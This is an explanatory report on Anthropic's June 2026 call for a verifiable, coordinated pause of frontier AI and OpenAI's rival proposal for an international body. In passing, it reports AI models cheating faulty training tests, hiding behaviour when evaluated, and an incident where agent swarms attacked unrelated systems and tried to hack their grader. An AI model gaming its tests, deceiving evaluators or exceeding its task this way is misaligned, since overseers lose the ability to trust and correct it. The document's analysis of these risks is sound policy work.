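# Anthropic's June 2026 call for a coordinated international way to pause frontier AI

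## What Anthropic published in June 2026

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops the Claude family of artificial intelligence (AI) models. Former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in January 2021 after disagreements over safety. The two companies now compete with Google DeepMind and others to build the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI. On 4 June 2026, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, in which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark warned that AI systems might soon design and build their own successors. They argued that the world should have a way to slow or pause frontier development, under conditions that rivals could check.

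The essay came from the Anthropic Institute, the company's in-house group for research on how advanced AI affects society. Anthropic set it up in March 2026 under Clark, a company co-founder, and merged three existing teams into it. One stress-tests models to find the limits of their abilities, another studies how people use AI, and the third tracks AI's effects on jobs and the economy. Much of the essay consists of data that the Institute's researchers can see but outsiders cannot, so its main evidence comes from an interested party and is hard to check independently.

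### What the essay asks for

Favaro and Clark write that the world would be better off with "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work at the frontier, because the extra time would let institutions and safety research keep up with the technology. They say nobody has that option today, since a company can stop its own work but cannot confirm that competitors in other countries have stopped theirs. They therefore ask first for ways for developers to check on one another, and for rules about what would start a pause, what would end it and who would settle disputes. Anthropic says it will do research towards this and discuss it with policymakers, researchers, civil society and other AI companies. It says only that it expects it would slow down or pause its own work if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

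Anthropic did not ask anyone to stop work in June 2026, and it proposed no date or length for a pause and no capability level that would trigger one. It did not recommend a unilateral pause, in which one company stops regardless of what the others do. It conceded that one lab could do this immediately, but said it would mostly change who is in the lead. It also said that AI does not yet build itself ("We are not there yet") and that this outcome is not inevitable. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* described the company as short on specifics, and Anthropic did not answer the magazine's questions about how a coordinated pause would work.

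Many headlines made the request sound stronger than it was. Nolan's Fortune report, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (2026), explained that the company favoured a pause only if several well-resourced labs in several countries stopped together, but the headline above it described Anthropic as urging "a global pause on development". The Straits Times ran an AFP story under the headline *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026). Its opening sentence attributed the proposal to signs that the latest models could escape human control. Favaro and Clark report no such signs, but they refer to rare cases of misbehaviour in today's models and worry that these could multiply over later generations.

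Scientific American came closer with a subheading about preparing for a coordinated slowdown. Clark gave an interview for Axios' same-day report, *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, which does not mention a pause. He said the "big story" was that AI progress would speed up in the coming years. That emphasis roughly matches the essay's, which discusses pausing in only a few paragraphs near the end.

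Because Anthropic asked for the means to freeze AI development, not for an immediate freeze, it can keep training new models without contradicting itself. One may still doubt that it wants those means to exist.

### How people build a frontier model, and what AI could take over

A modern AI model is a very large program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that are set by training rather than by hand. In a training run, the program makes predictions about huge amounts of text and other data, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the numbers after each error. Further training turns this predictor into an assistant, for instance by rewarding answers that pass a test. A frontier run can occupy many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. These chips and the time spent on them are usually called compute, which is among the largest costs of the business.

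Most of the human labour goes into the work surrounding the training run, which Anthropic divides into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the machines and monitor the training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. They commonly test ideas on small models first because full-scale runs are so expensive.

In *Import AI 455*, an issue of his newsletter, Clark (2026) writes that AI developers usually make progress by enlarging some part of a working system, such as the data or the compute, finding an engineering fix for whatever breaks, and then enlarging it again. Ideas that change the whole field, such as the transformer (the network design used in all current frontier models), come years apart.

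AI can take over this work a piece at a time. At the simplest level, a person names a task, such as repairing a broken export button, and the system writes the code. At the next level, the person gives only a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and the system works out the method. A system that took over experiments would propose a hypothesis, write the test, run it and interpret the result. To take over training runs, it would need control of the chips so it could start runs and detect and repair faults. The last piece would be deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach.

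In June 2026, Anthropic said it was partway to building an AI system that could design its own successor. It reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase and could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. Claude still had large gaps in its ability to choose goals, and Favaro and Clark treat those gaps as what keeps present systems from designing their own successors.

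If AI closed these gaps, recursive self-improvement would follow. An AI system would design and develop the next system without human help, that system would do the same, and so on. The pace of development would then depend on the supply of compute and any efficiency gains the systems found in using it, rather than on people.

The main uncertainty in the argument is whether the last gap will close, and Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, either because good research judgement does not come from adding data and compute or because chips and electricity run short. Favaro and Clark think this is unlikely, since none of the trends they measure has slowed yet. In the second, AI does most of the work while people still set directions and judge results. They think things are probably heading this way, and they point out that the parts of the process that have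 not sped up would limit overall progress. This had already happened at Anthropic, where engineers could not review code as fast as Claude produced it. The third is full recursive self-improvement.

Clark concedes that AI has not yet produced radical new ideas, but argues that it may not need them to improve itself. If most progress comes from patient scaling and repair, a system that is good at both can advance itself, though more slowly than an inventive one would. This argument depends on how much of past progress was routine, which Clark describes in general terms but does not measure.

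### Why the prospect raises a safety problem

Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Current methods are imperfect even with people closely involved. Clark gives the example of a faulty training exercise in which cheating earns the best score, so the model learns to cheat. A model may also behave well during a test while hiding what it would otherwise do, and models can often detect when they are being tested.

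Such faults could grow if models build their own successors over many generations. Clark gives the example of an alignment technique that carries over from one generation to the next with 99.9% accuracy. Accuracy after *n* generations would be 0.999 to the power *n*, or about 95% after 50 generations and 61% after 500. This assumes that every error persists and that no human or machine corrects any of them, so the example shows how a small flaw could grow but doesn't estimate how fast one would. Favaro and Clark also allow that sufficiently well-aligned models might find solutions that people have missed, or might have the sense to halt development if they could not. They call this one of the things they are least certain about.

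Anthropic fears a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. A pause would be most useful before that point, while people still understand the systems well enough to examine them.

### The sequence of events in May and June

On 4 May 2026, a month before the essay, Clark published a forecast that put the chance of AI research and development with no human involvement at 60% or more by the end of 2028. He meant a frontier model that could train its own successor autonomously. He put the chance by the end of 2027 at 30%, because he thinks research needs some creativity that AI has not yet shown in a major way. He did not expect it to happen in 2026, but he thought a demonstration with a smaller, cheaper model was possible within a year or two. Clark writes that if it has not happened by the end of 2028, that will have revealed a fundamental deficiency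 in the present approach.

He based his argument on the overall trend in public test results and product releases, and acknowledged that every individual test has flaws. The 60% figure is his considered judgement, not a calculation from those results. He is well placed to make that judgement, and his company is trying to automate parts of this same research.

On 7 May Anthropic (2026) published the Institute's research agenda, which covers four areas: the spread of AI through the economy, threats and society's resilience to them, the behaviour of AI systems in everyday use, and AI-driven research and development. On the last, the Institute's researchers ask how to measure the speed of AI research, and how to run a "fire drill" that would test the decisions of company leaders, boards and governments in an intelligence explosion. They also ask at what points anyone could slow the explosion,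 and whether governments or companies should hold that power.

Clark explained the term in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), published the same day, as a sudden period of extremely fast improvement in AI systems. He also restated his forecast more plainly, describing a system that a person could tell to "make a better version of yourself" and then leave to do the work. The agenda included a promise to publish more about how AI tools had sped up Anthropic's own work. The June essay, published four weeks later, fulfilled that promise and also discussed the question of slowing down.

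On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration for an initial public offering. The offering took place in November, and CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* that it was the largest in history. On 3 June OpenAI released *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), a plan for federal regulation in the United States. Favaro and Clark published their essay on 4 June.

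On 8 June, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and his colleague Pachocki wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that an international organisation should make it possible to slow frontier development when needed. Semafor reported that OpenAI had now joined Anthropic in both filing for a share offering and calling for a potential slowdown. President Trump also signed an executive order in the week of the essay. The Straits Times reported that the order gave the US government 30 days for a preliminary review of the most powerful American models before release.

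### The main views and what divides them

Anthropic's position is that it would pause frontier development if its rivals verifiably did the same. OpenAI holds that democratic governments, not any single lab or company, should decide the pace of AI development. Others want frontier development to stop without waiting for such arrangements. Their campaign dates back to at least March 2023, when an open letter asked for a six-month halt.

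Some critics think the danger is overstated. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that more AI-written code is a sign of a helpful technology, not "a great leap". He added that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown in any case. On a separate issue, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had already accused Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture", or using safety rules to hold back its competitors. Nolan notes that the company rejects the charge. Even if Sacks is right about Anthropic's motive, its warning could still be true.

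The main factual dispute is over how quickly AI is speeding up AI research, because a slow trend would leave time for ordinary regulation and a fast one might not. Many of the other disputes are practical. Computing work is easy to hide, so it is unclear whether anyone could verify a pause, and also whether rival companies and the governments of the United States and China would join one. Competition law may also be an obstacle, because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back. Another issue is what the companies have committed to do in the meantime. Anthropic's own record on this is mixed, since in February 2026 it dropped a pledge never to train a model without first guaranteeing that its safety measures were adequate.

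## Anthropic's argument for a conditional pause

Favaro and Clark argue that if AI keeps taking over the work of building AI, people may lose control of it. Extra time would lower the risk, but a careful developer that slowed down alone could hand the lead to a careless one. They conclude that developers need a way to slow down together, and they call for preparing it in advance.

Favaro and Clark raise an objection to the forecast themselves. Claude is still poor at choosing which problems to work on, and that choice may be what matters most in research. They answer that AI would speed up development even if it never learned to choose well, because people could spend nearly all their time choosing problems and leave the rest to Claude. Each researcher would then direct far more work. They also suspect that AI models will acquire research judgement, as they have acquired other skills they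 once lacked, such as explaining why a joke is funny.

That comparison may be too hopeful. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that coding and mathematics are easier to automate because their results are verifiable, whereas a prediction in natural science may need an experiment to test it, according to a World Economic Forum transcript. He thought that coming up with the right question was much harder still, and that one or two ingredients might be missing. A research direction may take months to prove good or bad, while anyone can judge the explanation of a joke in a moment, so there is much less feedback to train on for research.

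### Three possible futures

Favaro and Clark describe three ways things could go, without giving any of them a date or a probability.

In the mildest scenario, progress stalls for lack of research judgement, chips or electricity, and trends that look exponential today turn out to be S-curves, which rise steeply and then flatten. Even then, Anthropic expects existing models to bring about a great deal of change as more organisations adopt them. It cites Project Glasswing, in which its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious software flaws within weeks, so that fixing them became the slow part of cyber defence.

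They consider a stall unlikely because no trend they measure has slowed. This is strong evidence against a stall that is well under way, but much weaker evidence against one that is a year or two off. On a standard S-curve, a quantity that has reached a tenth of its ceiling is only about 10% below the exponential it started on, and the scatter in test results could easily hide a gap of that size. The bend becomes obvious only near the middle of the curve, where the quantity is half what the exponential would predict.

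The authors think that in the most likely future, people still set the direction and judge the results while AI does most of the remaining work. If the gains kept compounding, a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Governments could use the same capacity to watch whole populations, and propagandists could use it to tailor manipulation to each person.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, limits how much AI can speed up development. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). However large *s* becomes, the gain cannot exceed 1 / (1 − *p*). Favaro and Clark estimate that setting direction makes up a single-digit percentage of the work. If people kept 5% of the work, development could go at most 20 times faster, and if they kept 1%, at most 100 times. For 100 people to do the work of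 100,000, they would have to keep only 0.1%, and it is hard to see how they could really judge the results with so small a share. But even a twentyfold gain would fit twenty years of work at the old pace into one year.

In the most extreme future, full recursive self-improvement, people would mostly oversee and check what Anthropic calls a "virtual lab". Anthropic expects such systems to carry their skills into other sciences but thinks daily life would change more slowly than laboratory work. Learning what a drug does over decades of use would still take decades, and a more intelligent machine could not bring forward an election whose date is set by a constitution.

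In May, Clark forecast that AI would more likely than not be able to train its own successor by the end of 2028, which is a bolder view than the essay's. The two are compatible, because the future in which people still set directions may be a stage on the way to the one in which they don't. But Clark's forecast implies more urgency, and the essay, which he wrote with one co-author, doesn't mention it.

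By September, Anthropic's chief executive thought recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He applied the term "recursive self-improvement" to this growing ability, whereas Favaro and Clark reserve it for full autonomy.

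### How rare faults could compound

Favaro and Clark do not describe how today's rare faults would multiply as each model builds the next, but a mechanism is easy to imagine. A model that builds its successor would prepare the training data, write the tests and decide which results count as good. If it had learned to pass tests without doing the task, it might write tests that reward the same behavior, and its successor would then learn it more thoroughly. People would check a shrinking share of the work, so they would have fewer chances to notice.

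Unlike Clark's 99.9% example, the June argument leaves open whether faults grow or shrink. Suppose a model misbehaves in a small fraction *m* of cases, and each generation multiplies this fraction by *r*. After *n* generations the rate is *m* × *r*ⁿ. The problem fades if *r* is below 1, because each model repairs some of what it inherited, and grows if *r* is above 1, slowly at first. With a starting rate of 0.01% and an *r* of 1.5, numbers chosen only for illustration, the rate is still below 0.1% after five generations, but reaches about 0.6% after ten and 33% after twenty. People could easily overlook such a fault in the early generations, when it would be easiest to correct.

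Nobody knows what *r* would be, so Anthropic is uncertain about this part of its argument. Well-aligned models might push *r* below 1. Anthropic also concedes that people may be unable to build and verify the tools that would show "which trendline we are actually on". This second uncertainty is more worrying because, if models recognise tests and behave better during them, the measured rate of misbehaviour could fall while the real rate rises.

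Amodei later gave a reason for alarm that does not depend on compounding. He described an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the program that was grading them. The economic damage was minimal. Amodei argued that a more capable swarm with a similar level of misalignment could have done catastrophic damage, and he worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. On this view, the danger grows with capability even if the rate of misbehaviour stays the same. This argument extrapolates from an event that has happened, so it is better supported than the compounding argument, which concerns generations of models that do not yet exist.

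### Why extra time would help, and how a slowdown could backfire

Favaro and Clark say that slowing development would "likely be a good thing" if anyone could do it effectively, but they say little about how anyone would use the extra time.

Amodei took up that question in September. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compared studying them for alignment risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models, he wrote, are an almost endless source of insight into what goes wrong and how to build AI well. He believed an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, provided researchers used it to advance alignment. If he is right about current models, safety researchers would have plenty to study even during a complete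 halt. Amodei does not draw that conclusion, and he says the "pacing" he wants does not mean halting training or technical progress.

Favaro and Clark warn that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely let the least cautious developers catch up. The developers who respond to a call for restraint are likely to be the ones who already worry about the risks. If only they slow down, the most advanced models will increasingly come from developers who worry less. A slowdown that covers everyone at the frontier avoids this problem, which is why Anthropic makes its own restraint depend on its rivals'.

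Amodei made much the same argument in January, in the Davos conversation with Hassabis. He thought AI might surpass people at everything in one or two years, perhaps a little longer. Hassabis put the chance of a system with all human cognitive abilities at 50% by the end of the decade. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, Hassabis said it might be good to have "a slightly slower pace than we're currently predicting", so that society could get this right, but that this would require coordination. Amodei replied that he preferred Hassabis's timeline and wished the world had five to ten years. When Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, said he could just slow down, he replied that he couldn't, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce.

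But Amodei's remedy then was for the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China. That would leave a contest between him and Hassabis, which he was "very confident" the two of them could work out. On this view, a slowdown needs only the leading Western companies, as long as China lacks the chips to catch up. Favaro and Clark do not mention chip sales, and they want labs in several countries to stop together. Amodei (2026) has since combined the two approaches in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes that the United States seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

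Hassabis made similar remarks elsewhere that month. At Davos, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he would advocate a pause, to let regulation and society catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause too. He answered "I think so" and added that he had always hoped developers would collaborate scientifically as they neared artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks. The journalist Robert Wright reported the exchange, and the blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces it. In an interview before Davos for Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, he said it might be a good thing that component shortages were keeping AI from scaling faster.

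Two rival chief executives had said publicly, months before the June essay, that they would prefer a slower pace if others kept to it. Each was answering a hypothetical question or expressing a wish, not making a commitment. But their remarks suggest that Anthropic's position was not new in June, and that at least one major competitor did not reject it in principle.

### The conditions for a credible pause

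Favaro and Clark set out general conditions that a pause would have to meet before anyone could rely on it. Each condition leaves important details open.

| Condition | What Favaro and Clark do not say |
|---|---|
| Several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier take part | Which labs, how many, and how close to the frontier counts as near |
| The labs are in several countries | Which countries |
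| All of them agree to stop under the same conditions | Whether stopping covers training, small experiments, internal use or public release |
| Each can verify that the others have stopped | What evidence would be good enough, and who would collect it |
| No bad actor can use the slowdown to jump ahead in secret | What would happen to a developer that cheated or refused to join |
| Rules set out what triggers the pause | Whether the trigger would be a capability, an accident or something else |
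| Rules set out what lifts it | Whether it would end after a fixed time or when safety research met some standard |
| Someone adjudicates | Whether that would be a government, an international body or the companies |

Journalists filled in some of these gaps. CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) attributed to Anthropic the view that a pause would need companies in several countries, "most notably the US and China". That is a sensible reading, since the leading developers are in those countries, but Favaro and Clark name neither. Quartz (2026) described a way for developers and governments to slow AI together. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai described coordination among leading laboratories, which is closer to the original wording. Favaro and Clark want systems that let developers check on one another, and they mention policymakers only as people to consult.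 They do not say whether governments would enforce a pause, approve it or simply allow it.

The most important gap in Anthropic's proposal is that it does not specify what should trigger a pause. A subheading in the Scientific American report by Stokel-Walker (2026), *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, said that Anthropic wanted labs to prepare for a slowdown "if models begin building their own successors". This is the natural trigger to infer, but Anthropic does not say in the proposal that it should start a pause. Without an agreed threshold, two developers could look at the same model and disagree about whether to pause. When Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen, no rule obliged Anthropic or anyone else to respond. Hassabis suggested a more definite trigger in July. Semafor reported that he wanted companies to share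 new models with an American standards body 30 days before launch, and that labs could coordinate a slowdown if major risks came to light.

Favaro and Clark think the task is difficult and treat it as a problem of arms control. They compare it with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles and let each other's inspectors check. They say such arrangements took decades of building equipment and trust, and that AI does not allow that much time. They add that training runs are much easier to conceal than missile silos, so even noticing a violation would be hard. Gordon Goldstein, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026), also called the proposal a form of arms control that may be imperative but will be difficult to achieve.

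An opening proposal can reasonably leave such details to later negotiation, and Anthropic would invite suspicion if it wrote all the rules for its competitors. But without those details, the proposal had no terms that a government or rival could have accepted in June.

### What the commitment binds Anthropic to

In a single sentence about its own undertaking, Anthropic says that if systems for checking on other developers existed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that others at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

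The verb "expect" makes this a prediction about Anthropic's behaviour, so the company could act otherwise without breaking a promise. The sentence offers slowing down as an alternative to pausing, so a modest slowdown would satisfy it. It refers to "other developers" without saying "all", so it is unclear whether a single refusal would release Anthropic. Presumably Anthropic would also judge for itself whether the checks were good enough. Anthropic named no date, penalty or outside referee, and the wording gives no other party a right to enforce the statement.

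It is also somewhat unclear whether the essay represents Anthropic's position. It has two named authors and comes from the Anthropic Institute, whose research agenda says its work will shape the company's decisions, which is different from making them. But the essay uses "we" throughout, and its note about views that are not official company positions covers only the quotations from individual employees. A reader can fairly take the sentence as Anthropic's stated intention, though not as a decision of its board.

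Anthropic uses firmer language about work it can do alone. It says the Institute "will conduct research" and take actions to help build the systems a pause would need, organise conversations with outsiders, and publish the results. These promises are unconditional, so an outsider can check whether Anthropic has kept them.

A hedged commitment can still be useful. No company could sensibly promise to obey an agreement before seeing its terms, and rivals who know that Anthropic expects to reciprocate have a little more reason to negotiate. Anthropic would also be embarrassed to refuse a verifiable pause that its competitors had accepted. Yet the commitment requires nothing of the company until several other parties do something difficult, which they may never do. Its value therefore depends largely on how hard Anthropic works to make that happen.

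Amodei's later statements make Anthropic's support for a pause look weaker. In November he wrote that he continued to think stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI offers great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. A verified pause that included those states would address the first reason but not the other two. So his reasoning seems to count even against the kind of pause that Anthropic said in June it expected to join, unless he meant only a long or one-sided halt. He still believes developers must slow down, which is consistent with the other half of the June sentence.

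In the same passage, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This commitment did not depend on what rivals did, so as written it goes further than the June commitment, though Anthropic would decide when it applied. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November. Pausing releases does not require halting development, since a company can keep training a model that it does not sell.

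### The promised conversations

Favaro and Clark promised discussions in the coming months on full recursive self-improvement and better ways for developers to coordinate. They added, "We'll publish what comes out of it." Axios reported the same day that Anthropic planned to engage lawmakers on the subject.

No published result of these conversations had come to light by early December 2026. Some may have taken place in private and may have influenced Amodei's autumn essays, but where he sets out his three steps and his principles for legislation, he does not present them as a result of the conversations.

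Anthropic has also described a separate series of discussions with outsiders. The first discussions were about moral formation, or how a character acquires its values. Anthropic planned to include legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions later, and to discuss how AI is changing work, institutions and the distribution of power. Those subjects overlap with the June essay's concerns, but Anthropic did not present the series as the promised talks on coordinating a slowdown.

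## OpenAI's argument for an international body led by governments

OpenAI agrees with Anthropic that the world may need to slow frontier AI, but it would leave that decision to governments. It argues that competing companies and countries find it hard to hold back, so a public body should set common standards and coordinate a slowdown if necessary. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI gave several descriptions of this body, which differed on whether China would belong to it and whether it could slow AI development.

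### The 2023 proposal

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then three of OpenAI's leaders, set out an early version of this argument in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought AI might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years, and that something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would eventually have to oversee any project above a certain level of capability or compute. This body could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how widely they deployed a model. Projects below that level would be exempt. Companies could start by adopting some of the rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then put them into law.

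They also suggested that the leading developers might agree, with the new authority's backing, to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. Altman and Brockman returned to a similar idea in November 2026. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they wanted AI labs to agree on limits to superintelligence and to require safeguards before each increase in capability.

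In their 2023 proposal, the three called for a speed limit on AI development and thought that stopping it altogether was unrealistic. They argued that the benefits were too large, the cost of building such systems fell every year, and more and more groups were trying to build them. Stopping them all would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. A speed limit has much the same weakness, because its enforcers would also have to find projects that secretly exceeded it. The three hoped that tracking compute and energy use would make this possible.

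Altman has often returned to the nuclear comparison. In July 2024 he also named ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, as a possible model, according to Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024). He pointed out that the US government had established it. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* quoted him as saying that the world may need "something like an IAEA" that could respond rapidly as circumstances changed.

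### What the nuclear agency can and cannot do

In 1946 the United States proposed that the United Nations control nuclear resources, as CISAC's *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now* recounts. The Soviet Union opposed the plan, and it was never adopted. The IAEA, founded in 1957, has a more modest role. It helps countries use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and checks that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

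Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and let the agency check it. Inspectors measure the material, compare it with the country's records, and install seals and cameras. Most countries have also accepted an additional agreement that lets inspectors look more widely for undeclared nuclear work. If the agency's board finds that a country has broken its obligations, the board can report it to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions.

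The agency cannot force its way into a country, forbid it to enrich uranium or punish it. Its safety standards are advice unless a government adopts them. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors checked its declared sites. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. The authority OpenAI proposed in 2023 would have been stronger than the agency it was named after, because it would have had the power to restrict deployment.

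Inspection is also weakest for the most heavily armed countries. The treaty recognises five nuclear powers, including the United States and China, and these countries choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspectors. The leading AI developers are in those two countries, so a close copy of the IAEA would have the least access in the countries where it most needed to inspect. China's membership of the agency is good evidence that rivals can sit in one organisation, but much weaker evidence that they would let outsiders limit their most important programmes.

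### The proposals of May and early June 2026

On 13 May, hours before President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Beijing, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company would support a global AI body led by the United States, with China as a member. He gave the IAEA as a model, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). He said one way to build the body would be to connect the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's office for testing advanced models, with the safety institutes other countries were creating. On China's role, he said only that countries including China could "potentially participate". White House officials had previously indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

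Three weeks later OpenAI released *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal regulation that mostly concerns US institutions. It argues that the federal government has resources no company can match, such as classified intelligence, weapons expertise and the ability to coordinate with allies. OpenAI wants Congress to make CAISI permanent and, once the office has enough staff and skill, to require it to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI would also measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, so that elected governments could make informed decisions about the pace of development. OpenAI defines that term much more broadly than Favaro and Clark do, applying it to any AI that speeds up AI development.

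Under the blueprint, the developer decides whether to release a model. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and say how it had responded. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could go ahead without penalty. An analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology concluded that the requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. It also found that there were no agreed methods yet for measuring recursive self-improvement or loss of control. Congress might override state AI laws, as OpenAI wants, before the federal system meant to replace them could function.

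A check before public release would also miss models that a company uses only internally, which are the ones that would do AI research. OpenAI therefore proposes that independent organisations certified by CAISI carry out separate, periodic assessments of powerful internal systems and of progress towards recursive self-improvement. This is a sensible addition, but the assessors would report to CAISI, which still could not order anyone to stop.

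Internationally, OpenAI wants the safety institutes to develop shared measurements and eventually help governments judge whether others are keeping to agreed safeguards. But in the blueprint, OpenAI calls on "democratic nations" to cooperate and asks the United States to tighten its export controls on chips. The blueprint does not include Lehane's invitation to China.

The post of 8 June by Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, contains the company's clearest statement about slowing down. They think an international organisation should "ultimately" exist to coordinate the leading AI efforts to reduce catastrophic risk, and that a slowdown would let safety, alignment and society's ability to cope keep pace. Their proposal is as short on detail as Anthropic's from the week before. They do not say which countries would belong, how they would vote, what would trigger a slowdown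 or whether the organisation could order a company to comply.

The same post lists an automated AI researcher as the first of OpenAI's three main goals. Altman and Pachocki believe that by March 2028 AI systems working alongside the company's staff may do "a significant fraction" of its research. They also expect automated AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. OpenAI is therefore trying to build the technology most likely to make a slowdown necessary. Altman and Pachocki defend this goal by arguing that alignment is a hard research problem and that people will need AI's help to solve it in time. That argument holds only if automated research improves safety at least as fast as it improves capability, and they offer no evidence that it will. They want the system to remain steerable and connected to people, which would stop short of full recursive self-improvement.

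### The offer to the G7

Altman took the idea to the G7 summit in Évian, France, where the leaders of seven wealthy democracies had lunch with AI executives on 17 June. The leaders had an immediate reason to worry about depending on American AI because, five days earlier, the Trump administration had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic had taken them offline. President Macron called this a "strictly nationalist" reaction, according to Newsday's *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026).

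Altman told the G7 leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." He said that technologists know a great deal about AI but have no special wisdom about humanity. The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026) carried these remarks in excerpts that OpenAI released. Altman asked for an international forum that would set globally accepted standards for testing, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and give nations a place to cooperate. Axios' *New global order* (2026) confirmed his remarks. The forum he described is weaker than the institution in the post of 8 June, because a forum for discussion and testing standards need not have any power to slow development.

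The executives disagreed about China and about who should have access to the technology. Amodei wanted a US-led coalition that excluded China and cooperated on chips and access to frontier models, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Altman rejected this approach and said that once guardrails were in place "we must err toward human liberty", according to Sky News's *AI's most powerful bosses deliver message to world leaders*. That remark is about who may use AI and does not address who would help write the rules. Lehane told reporters after the lunch that the forum would be for "the different democratic countries", according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). The two companies may therefore have been closer on membership than Sky's account implies.

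Lehane also said that the United States would lead the process and that common standards could help other countries keep access to frontier models, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reported that the lunch produced no binding commitments.

Altman made this link between standards and access central to his proposal in a Financial Times article on 1 July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reported that he wanted a US-led forum of government representatives, independent technical experts and others. The forum would act as "a governance mechanism over the labs" and guard against commercial pressure to race unsafely. It would also make the technology available to participating nations and companies that followed the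 rules.

The nuclear agency rests on a comparable bargain, in which countries accept inspections and receive help with civilian nuclear technology. Access to frontier AI would be a strong inducement for a country with no leading developer. It would matter much less to China, which builds its own models, and hardly at all to the United States, which would be supplying the technology. Other governments also had reason to doubt after June that following the rules would guarantee them access, since the US government had just cut off foreign users without consulting any forum.

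On 15 July, Lehane (2026) repeated Altman's offer in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* and described a US-led global framework based on democratic values. He wrote that federal legislation would be its foundation, and he did not mention China. In two months, OpenAI's public position had moved from a body that might include China to one that democracies would run.

### How the proposal differs from Anthropic's

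OpenAI and Anthropic both want a way to slow AI development, but Anthropic did not ask for a watchdog, and the companies differ on several other points. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* treated their June statements as much the same request.

| | OpenAI, May to July 2026 | Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Governments, with the United States in the lead | Left open; developers would check on one another |
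| Powers | A coordinated slowdown in the post of 8 June; standards, analysis and access in the July article | Agreed rules for starting, ending and adjudicating a pause |
| China | A possible member in May; absent from the democratic framework of July | The essay wants labs in several countries but names none; Amodei would exclude China from his G7 coalition |
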